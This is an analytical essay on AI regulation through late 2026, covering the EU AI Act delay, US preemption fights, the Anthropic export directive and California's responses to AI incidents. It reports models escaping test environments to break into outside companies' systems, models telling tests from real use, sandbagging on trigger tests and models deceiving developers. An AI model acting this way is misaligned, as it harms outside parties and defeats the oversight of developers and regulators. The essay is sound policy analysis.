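European legislators kept the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but postponed most of them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to begin. Developers of systems that help decide on jobs, loans or public benefits now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, the deadline was extended by a year, to 2 August 2028.

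The European Commission had a reasonable case for the delay. The duties are general, and companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards to know whether they complied, but the bodies writing those standards had missed their deadline. Enforcing the duties without them might have punished companies for guessing wrong. But the Commission was also under pressure from industry. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause at the time, but the Commission proposed the delay less than five months later.

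The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. Postponing the duties by 16 months extends this exemption to systems released during those months. A company that sells hiring software in October 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge feared.

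The Omnibus did not change the chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule. The bans on practices such as social scoring also stayed in force.

Legislators delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which address discrimination that has already hurt people, including thousands of Dutch parents. They left intact the chapter on general-purpose models, which addresses catastrophes that have not happened. This does not fit the idea that rules without victims are the easiest to weaken. The difference is probably due to which companies the duties cover. The high-risk duties apply to a great many companies across European industry, while the heaviest duties on models apply to a handful of developers, most of them American, and several of these had already signed the Code of Practice. Victims of a biased algorithm also have little political influence,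 because they are scattered and many never learn that software played a part in the decision.

### Legislative time and model releases

The next table compares the speed of legislation with the pace of one developer, Anthropic, by counting announced versions of its leading public model since the first Claude in March 2023. Totals that run into 2026 are minimums because they include only two models from that year, Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Fable in June. Colorado's law concerned discrimination by AI systems rather than frontier models, but it shows that a law enacted quickly can have little effect.

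| Law | Proposal | Enactment | First enforceable day | Releases before enactment | Releases before first enforceable day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 (fines) | 4 | At least 13 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 21 April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 4 | At least 13 so far |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | 17 May 2024 | None; replacement due 1 January 2027 | 0 | At least 9 so far |
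| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | None; vetoed 29 September 2024 | None | 2 before the veto | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 4 | 5 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 4 | At least 6 so far |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar bill by June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 (filing) | At least 5 | At least 5 so far |

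SB 53 became enforceable in just under a year, faster than any of the other laws, but Anthropic released five versions of Claude in that time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on the day Newsom signed the law. Colorado's legislature finished its bill before Anthropic released a new version, but the state has not yet enforced it.

The counts somewhat overstate the pacing problem. Some of the versions were modest upgrades, and a law that applies to every new model does not become obsolete when the next one appears. SB 53 missed five versions but covers those that followed. The relevant number is how many dangerous models a developer releases before the law applies. So far no release has caused a catastrophe, but a delay would do the most damage if the first model capable of causing one were released during it.

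### Washington against the states

Congress can override state law by passing a valid statute, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to a large budget bill. Bullock says it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt that November also failed. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes how House Republican leaders reportedly considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill.

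President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws in court. The order also barred any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous" from receiving part of a federal broadband fund. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the administration also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

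Four days after the executive order, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The following July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power either (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026, reports both objections). By then Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC used as its example, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

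Colorado was the first state to face the federal government in court over an AI law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) recounts that xAI sued on 9 April 2026, about twelve weeks before the law was due to take effect. The company argued that the law violated free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on states' power over interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of all three parties, including Colorado's Attorney General. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May that relies mostly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

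Colorado gave up the law before any court had ruled on it, so a lawsuit can weaken a rule without succeeding. The suit was not the only cause. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and in August 2025, before the order existed, the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that in October the case was still open and enforcement still suspended, while the Attorney General prepared rules for the replacement law.

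Minnesota banned technology that produces fake nudes of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused to block the law on 4 September and that xAI appealed the same day.

A judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification" mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The state's interest in protecting people from sexualised images also counted, but less. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". A company that sued promptly might do better against a similar law.

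By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling that federal policy overrides a state AI law. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. States also kept legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI.

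### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption mainly argue that state rules conflict with one another and that they weaken the United States in its competition with China. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's demand in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Trump also said China would easily catch up if states kept their own rules. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also linked preemption to this competition, and Lawfare quotes its goal of "global AI dominance".

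The first argument is weak against the current frontier laws. The three states copied from one another, and a developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest. If New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, a report filed within 72 hours satisfies both. A conflict would arise only if one state required what another prohibited. The argument is stronger against laws on discrimination, chatbots and hiring, where states define the same terms differently.

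Supporters of preemption also have a better version of the argument. If every developer follows the strictest state's rules, Illinois in effect sets policy for companies in California, and voters elsewhere have no say. Congress is the more natural body to decide, particularly on risks to national security. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that only the federal government has the expertise and constitutional standing to handle such risks.

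The state laws can hardly decide a race with China, because they require little that the leading American developers did not already do. China also regulates its own developers, and since August 2023 it has required security assessments of many generative AI services offered to the public. Competition with China would be a stronger argument against a licensing system that could delay an American model for months, but no state has enacted one.

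### The draft Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act, which offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. It would have required safety frameworks and incident reports much like California's. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for companies' documents, which would have addressed frameworks as thin as xAI's.

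In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe to release. A rule meant to prevent harm most needs to influence these steps.

It is unclear how many laws the draft would have overridden. Some commentators thought it would override only the three frontier laws. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than how its drafters describe it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated. On that reading, the draft would also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps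 several states' chatbot laws, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock considers the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI anyone had published, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a national rule based on what people knew in 2026 might stay in place long after newer models had made it outdated.

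He also found that the federal draft would have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but did not clearly specify what would happen if the auditor judged the developer's safeguards inadequate. Like the state laws it would have replaced, it gave nobody clear power to stop a release.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption when they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar new state duties on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Like Trump's order, it proposed sparing state laws that protect minors. Both plans would thus keep rules with identifiable young victims but replace laws on catastrophic risk. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws on catastrophic risk stand too. Illinois could then keep its audits if whoever compares them with the federal ones finds them more protective.

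## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries, so they were near misses compared with a catastrophe, but they were real intrusions for the organisations affected. If near misses now lead to binding laws as disasters used to, these should have led to laws that bind developers. By 5 December 2026 they had led to an order from California's governor, a detailed set of proposals and a stalled Senate draft, but neither Congress nor California had imposed a new safety duty on the developers.

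Near misses have only sometimes led to new rules. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did not produce an international duty to report nuclear accidents, but Congress tightened the drug law after thalidomide, which the United States had largely escaped. Thalidomide's thousands of victims in other countries showed Americans what they had avoided, while the AI break-ins had no comparable victims.

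### Mythos and the export directive

The US government took its most forceful step before the break-ins. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, though no law required it to, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House then considered requiring developers to submit their models for review before release, which would have come close to licensing, but President Trump settled on a voluntary scheme. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) explains that Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

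Ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic alone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered both Mythos and Fable, the constrained public version of Mythos. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. In response, it shut off both models for everyone.

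The department did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identifies the likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately require a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China, but it had never sent one this broad. It was reportedly concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

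The controls lasted 18 days. Officials first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos, and the department withdrew the letter on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These commitments were voluntary only in a limited sense, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke them.

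At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month and delayed its public launch, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". In June 2026, the American government interrupted one release and delayed another without any AI safety law. That is more than the state laws can do. But neither the letter nor the request set requirements for companies in advance, as a rule would. Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, it may have only private orders of this kind, which leave the industry and the public unaware of the threat.

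Export law is also poorly suited to most of what can go wrong with a model. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he referred to the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaches people or uses that the exporter had no permission to supply. A model that escapes from one American company's test computers into another's network may involve no export.

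### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

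The full number of incidents may be much larger. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) adds that some of the hacking went undetected for months and that individuals apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products. Neither document gives a figure for the damage or describes how close anyone came to making a weapon.

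Some incidents went undetected for months, which is a problem for any law that relies on reporting, because developers can't report what they haven't noticed. A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference in those cases, but better monitoring of tests might have. Much of the public evidence also comes from investigations by the companies themselves, which had an interest in how the incidents looked.

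### California's order and proposals

Newsom signed the order on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. It binds state agencies and requires nothing of developers. By 16 November the state's Government Operations Agency had to recommend whether California could usefully amend its laws in at least four ways:

- place independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits;
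- have outsiders verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have outsiders keep checking that it works;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent ones.

The last item was necessary because the existing definition mostly requires death or injury. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out that the audits and the kill switch were both in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Its yearly audits would have begun in 2026, so auditors might already have been at work when the models broke out, though it is hard to know whether they would have found a badly configured test environment.

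The order also set deadlines for implementing two laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire these organisations or auditors. The order requires the agency to publish its criteria for the SB 813 organisations by 1 May 2027.

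The resulting proposals, which Newsom published on 18 November, went well beyond the order. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training and development as well as after release. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In an emergency, it could also order a model's immediate shutdown. SB 1047 would have required the state to go to court first, so the new proposals are in some respects stronger than that bill, which Newsom thought too strict.

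Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) collects favourable reactions, but the governor's office supplied the material and could leave out critics. Charlie Bullock, who had criticised both the state laws and the federal draft, called the report "excellent" and said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's release describes a power to impose a cap, which is weaker than a ban because officials may never use it.

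Newsom, who leaves office in January, said on 1 December that he would sign another order the following week to let agencies start administrative work on AI laws before the legislature had passed them. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four legislators had drafted bills based on the November proposals. Newsom did not name them, but State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to regulate the pace of AI development.

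The planned order could shorten the wait between a law's enactment and the day it can be enforced, but it can't make the legislature vote. Newsom wanted a special session so that the laws could take effect immediately. A law passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and the decision to call a special session will probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. He has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

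### Congress and the White House

The Senate's draft bill would give the federal government the power it had improvised in June. Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms, which Reuters learned from aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

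Reuters' later report *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. Under these terms, a company could apparently release a model unless the government objected, as drug companies could under the 1938 Act. The proposal would still pass the release test, which no American AI law does. But the senators had published no text, and they disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

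The talks gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. Cruz had scheduled a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, for before the August recess, but cancelled it to focus on child safety. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill the next week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), she expected "a rocky road ahead". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait until after the election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress.

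Other federal bills also remained proposals. On 4 June, Roll Call had already described a growing number of AI frameworks in Congress, but the FRONTIER Act had not passed, even after its November revision, and the SAFE AI Act was still only an outline.

Even a bill that passed both chambers would need a president willing to sign it. In September Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". His tone later softened, but *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while conceding that AI's bad elements needed careful management.

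### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

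*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before the dedicated British AI law that a parliamentary committee called for in September. G20 agreements are not usually legally binding, so Britain may spend 2027 negotiating principles and still have to write the statute afterwards. But a shared commitment might reassure governments that fear slowing only their own companies.

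The table gives the status of each measure on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos | April | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Federal review scheme | 2 June | Voluntary | No developer |
| Export directive | 12 to 30 June | Binding, then withdrawn | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department | By 30 June | Voluntary, under threat of new controls | Nobody by statute |
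| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | September | Binding, but voluntary for developers | State agencies and registered auditors |
| California's order N-9-26 | 18 September | Binding | State agencies |
| Senate draft | September | Proposed, with no public text | Nobody yet |
| FRONTIER Act | July, revised November | Proposed | Nobody yet |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Proposed | Nobody yet |
| California's safety proposals | 18 November | Proposed | Nobody yet |
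| California's second order | Announced 1 December | Planned, not signed | State agencies, if signed |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Proposed | Nobody yet |

### Did the break-ins cause the response?

Governments took the measures of April to June before the break-ins, in response to what Mythos and Fable could do or what officials feared foreign users might do with them.

Newsom's order cites the incidents as a reason, but a politician's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision. The order's date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Newsom has made a major decision on AI every September since 2023: an executive order that year, the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, the signing of SB 53 in 2025 and the new order in 2026. The legislature finishes its main work at the end of August and the governor must then sign or veto its bills, so California tends to make AI policy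 in September whether or not anything has gone wrong. SB 813 and AB 1405 had been before the legislature since February 2025, and Newsom would have had to decide on them in September 2026 even without the incidents.

The content of the proposals is more useful for judging whether the break-ins prompted them. The audits and the shutdown requirement date from 2024, so the break-ins may have revived them but did not inspire them. The wider definition of a reportable incident responds directly to the break-ins, much as the new-drug section of 1938 responded to the elixir deaths. The cap on recursive self-improvement does not, because breaking into a company's network is not evidence that a model can design a better model. The cap is better explained by rising capability, particularly the companies' growing use of AI to build AI.

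A public warning may also have mattered more than the incidents. Early in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, which several other industry leaders endorsed. Newsom signed his order days later, although reports of the break-ins had been public since July. The facts about thalidomide had likewise been published months before the *Washington Post* made Frances Kelsey a heroine and Congress acted.

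Experts had been warning of extinction since 2023 without persuading Newsom to seek a power to shut models down. The resignation probably had more effect because people had just read about models escaping their tests, and insiders' explanations of their fears probably made the break-ins seem more ominous. With only one episode, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The warning can't have started the Senate talks, because Cruz had scheduled and cancelled his markup before it.

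Public opinion is often offered as a rival explanation, and the Lost Coast Outpost story attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. If the break-ins caused that alarm, however, they influenced him through public opinion. Testing whether they did would require polls from before and after July, ideally comparing people who had heard of the incidents with people who had not.

The elections explain only part of the response. Newsom was not on the ballot, though he is a likely presidential candidate in 2028 and had reason to contrast himself with Trump. On the day of his order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate to succeed him had committed to firm policies on AI safety. If strict rules had clearly won votes, one of them would presumably have promised some. Becerra made his pledge in November, after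 he had won. In the Senate, the election mainly gave the negotiators a reason to stop.

Rising AI capability is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because it may lie behind everything else, including both the incidents and the new policies. More capable models are better at breaking into systems, and they also frighten their developers and give legislators more to worry about. But capability rose gradually, and California's existing law already addressed it through disclosure. The break-ins better explain the attempt to rewrite the reporting rules, and perhaps the speed of the order, though they explain very little of what happened in Washington.

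### How far the old sequence has run

California has gone through most of the steps that used to turn a stalled proposal into a law, but without a disaster. It had a vetoed bill to borrow from, the break-ins made the hazard visible, Becerra, who had made no commitment, promised a law, and the state has proposed new provisions. It has not yet held a vote. Congress also had drafts before the break-ins, but the obstruction there has continued since.

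It is too early to say that the sequence has broken off. On 5 December, 128 days had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure. The drilling regulator took 178 days after Deepwater Horizon to finish its safety-management rule, and the same interval here would end on 24 January 2027. Congress took 257 days to pass a law after the first reports of elixir deaths, which for California would mean 13 April. If the state has enacted compulsory standards by then, a series of near misses will have led to rules about as fast as a hundred deaths did in 1937 and 1938. If it enacts none during the 2027 session, the most likely explanation will be that attention faded, as it usually does, and that there were no bereaved families to revive it.

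Illinois is only a partial precedent, because its bill was already under way when the House sponsor cited the decision to withhold the Mythos model, and that decision was closer to a warning than to an incident.

The events of 2026 provide mixed evidence on whether legislators hold back out of ignorance or because they fear slowing AI development while competitors do not. A clear demonstration of danger led California's governor to propose stricter rules after rejecting similar ones, which suggests that ignorance had been the obstacle. It changed little in Washington, where Trump remained committed to speed because of competition with China. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers during the incidents but announced no order against a model, so even a government with binding powers may respond slowly or in private.

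### Whether alarm serves the large developers

Trump's charge of conspiracy is a crude version of a reasonable argument that large developers can benefit from public fear. A slowdown would help the leading company stay ahead, stories about dangerous models publicize their power, and a federal safety law could free the companies from state laws they dislike. Safety rules also cost small firms proportionately more. If a year of outside testing cost $10 million, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend half a per cent of it on testing, while one with $20 million would spend half. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford outside monitoring, have both said they will commit to it.

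One detail of the California proposals supports the sceptics. In his order, Newsom asked about placing verifiers in the laboratories of large frontier developers, but the November press release calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Applied literally, that wording would cover firms that have never trained a frontier model. Legislators could avoid this by keeping SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

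The theory explains the whole episode poorly, though. The break-ins exposed four of the richest developers to lawsuits and investigation, and Anthropic lost the use of its newest product for 19 days because of the alarm in June. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, whose main ideas California has now revived. A company's interest in a rule is also weak evidence about whether the hazard exists. DuPont expected to profit from international limits on CFCs, which were in fact thinning the ozone layer.

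The sceptics have a stronger case when they complain that the public has to take the developers' word for so much. The companies ran the tests, investigated the failures and wrote most of the accounts, and they could have understated the danger as easily as exaggerated it. People who suspect the industry of inventing the danger therefore have as much reason to want independent verification as people who fear the models.

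## Ways to regulate in time under uncertainty

People who think AI companies exaggerate the danger and people who fear the companies' models both want better evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do until they have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policy.

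The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, except that an early rule can also become as hard to change as the technology. Bengio and colleagues also explain why evidence about AI arrives slowly. A model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards, which they call an "evaluation gap". Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

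### Should rules wait for proof of harm?

One argument for waiting for proof before regulating AI is that nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes, because none has happened. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replies in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) that people can sometimes foresee a disaster before it first happens. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt after more than a century of quiet, and before September 2001 the FBI had information that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft. The volcano is a poor comparison, because it had erupted before and geologists could study the deposits. The 2001 attacks are a closer one, though the relevant warnings were much easier to pick out afterwards.

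In the other version, governments should hold back because nobody knows which safety practices to require. The Center for AI Policy thinks the existing tests are much better than nothing. It argues that even if they were worthless, that would only be a reason not to impose particular safeguards. A government could still make developers analyse their models and report how much they spend on cybersecurity or how many chips they use.

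This reply is sound, but a rule can be both early and well founded only if test results and near misses count as proof. AI companies hold most of that evidence, so the law would first have to make them disclose it. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from around the world say policymakers could greatly help by setting up such reporting.

Opponents of a rule can always ask for more evidence, as the cigarette makers did for years. Reports are therefore more likely to lead to a timely rule if someone has decided beforehand what finding would be enough to justify it.

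### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now but spend very freely on the ability to regulate well. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody can say what form it will take, and that its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. They also assume that institutions take years to build. If so, a government that waits until the danger is obvious to start building them will be late.

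Bullock and Winter recommend confidential reports to a federal agency, independent audits, government testing of models, and protection for employees who report serious dangers. They expect the burden on companies to be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and later officials abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Hiring experts would cost governments more. Bullock (2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and he and Winter think even Britain spends far too little. Given the stakes, they would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money spent on any one measure is wasted.

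Radical optionality addresses the information half of Collingridge's dilemma and should help the government respond faster once a danger is clear. It does much less about the power half, since businesses keep building on the models while officials learn. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, and they cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. That is a serious reason for restraint, but without those powers officials could understand a danger and have no authority to stop it. By their account, a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Mythos in April 2026 without any warning. With better reporting, the government would have known about such a model, but the release would still have been legal.

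### Committing in advance

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what evidence would be enough to require action. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. In its main example, X is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help, and could store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it could not meet both conditions, it would have to stop.

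If-then rules address both parts of the dilemma. Legislators can decide what they would want done if the danger were real without knowing whether it is, and they create the duty before many people depend on the model. Such a rule may also be easier to agree on, because anyone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond testing.

It is hard to measure whether a model could help novices make a weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could make a real one, which nobody should try. Researchers can set them comparable tasks with harmless substitutes, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quick tests that are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the danger threshold, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

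Anthropic (2026) reports that when its models began to pass quick tests for biology, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic introduced safeguards anyway, though it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

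Enforcement was the other problem, because the commitment was voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and turned its plans for future safeguards into nonbinding public goals. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer keep the promise to pause or delay, and that the company attributed the change to competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

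A statute could bind all competitors at once, which is the main reason to prefer one to a company's promise. In the essay *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht doubts that a law that takes effect only when a trigger is met would work. If the trigger is vague, such as an expert panel's verdict, companies cannot tell when the law will apply. If it is a precise test score, they can train a model to suit the test or have it underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Leicht adds that politicians earn little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

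These objections are strongest against a trigger that depends on one score. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts a method from banking, where banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. A model would face tighter controls if it had more computing power, autonomy and reach, or if few independent people had tested it. Mehta would weight each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access, multiplying it by 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and by 0.2 for ordinary use from outside. A thousand fully independent hours of ordinary use would then count as 200, while 300 with full access would count as 300, so a developer would gain little from many shallow tests. These figures are placeholders, and a regulator would need to set the real ones. Mehta notes that neither of the two American offices proposed for the job has a mandate to demand reports or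 enforce the rules.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, raises a harsher objection by imagining the commitments people would have written in 2020. A model that appeared to deceive its developers would have seemed an obvious reason to pause, yet models have since done this and developers have carried on. One could reply that people in 2020 would have set the trigger too low, because they did not foresee that researchers could provoke deception in models that otherwise did little harm. But a developer could make the same excuse about any trigger once its model had met it.

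### Letting an agency revise the definitions

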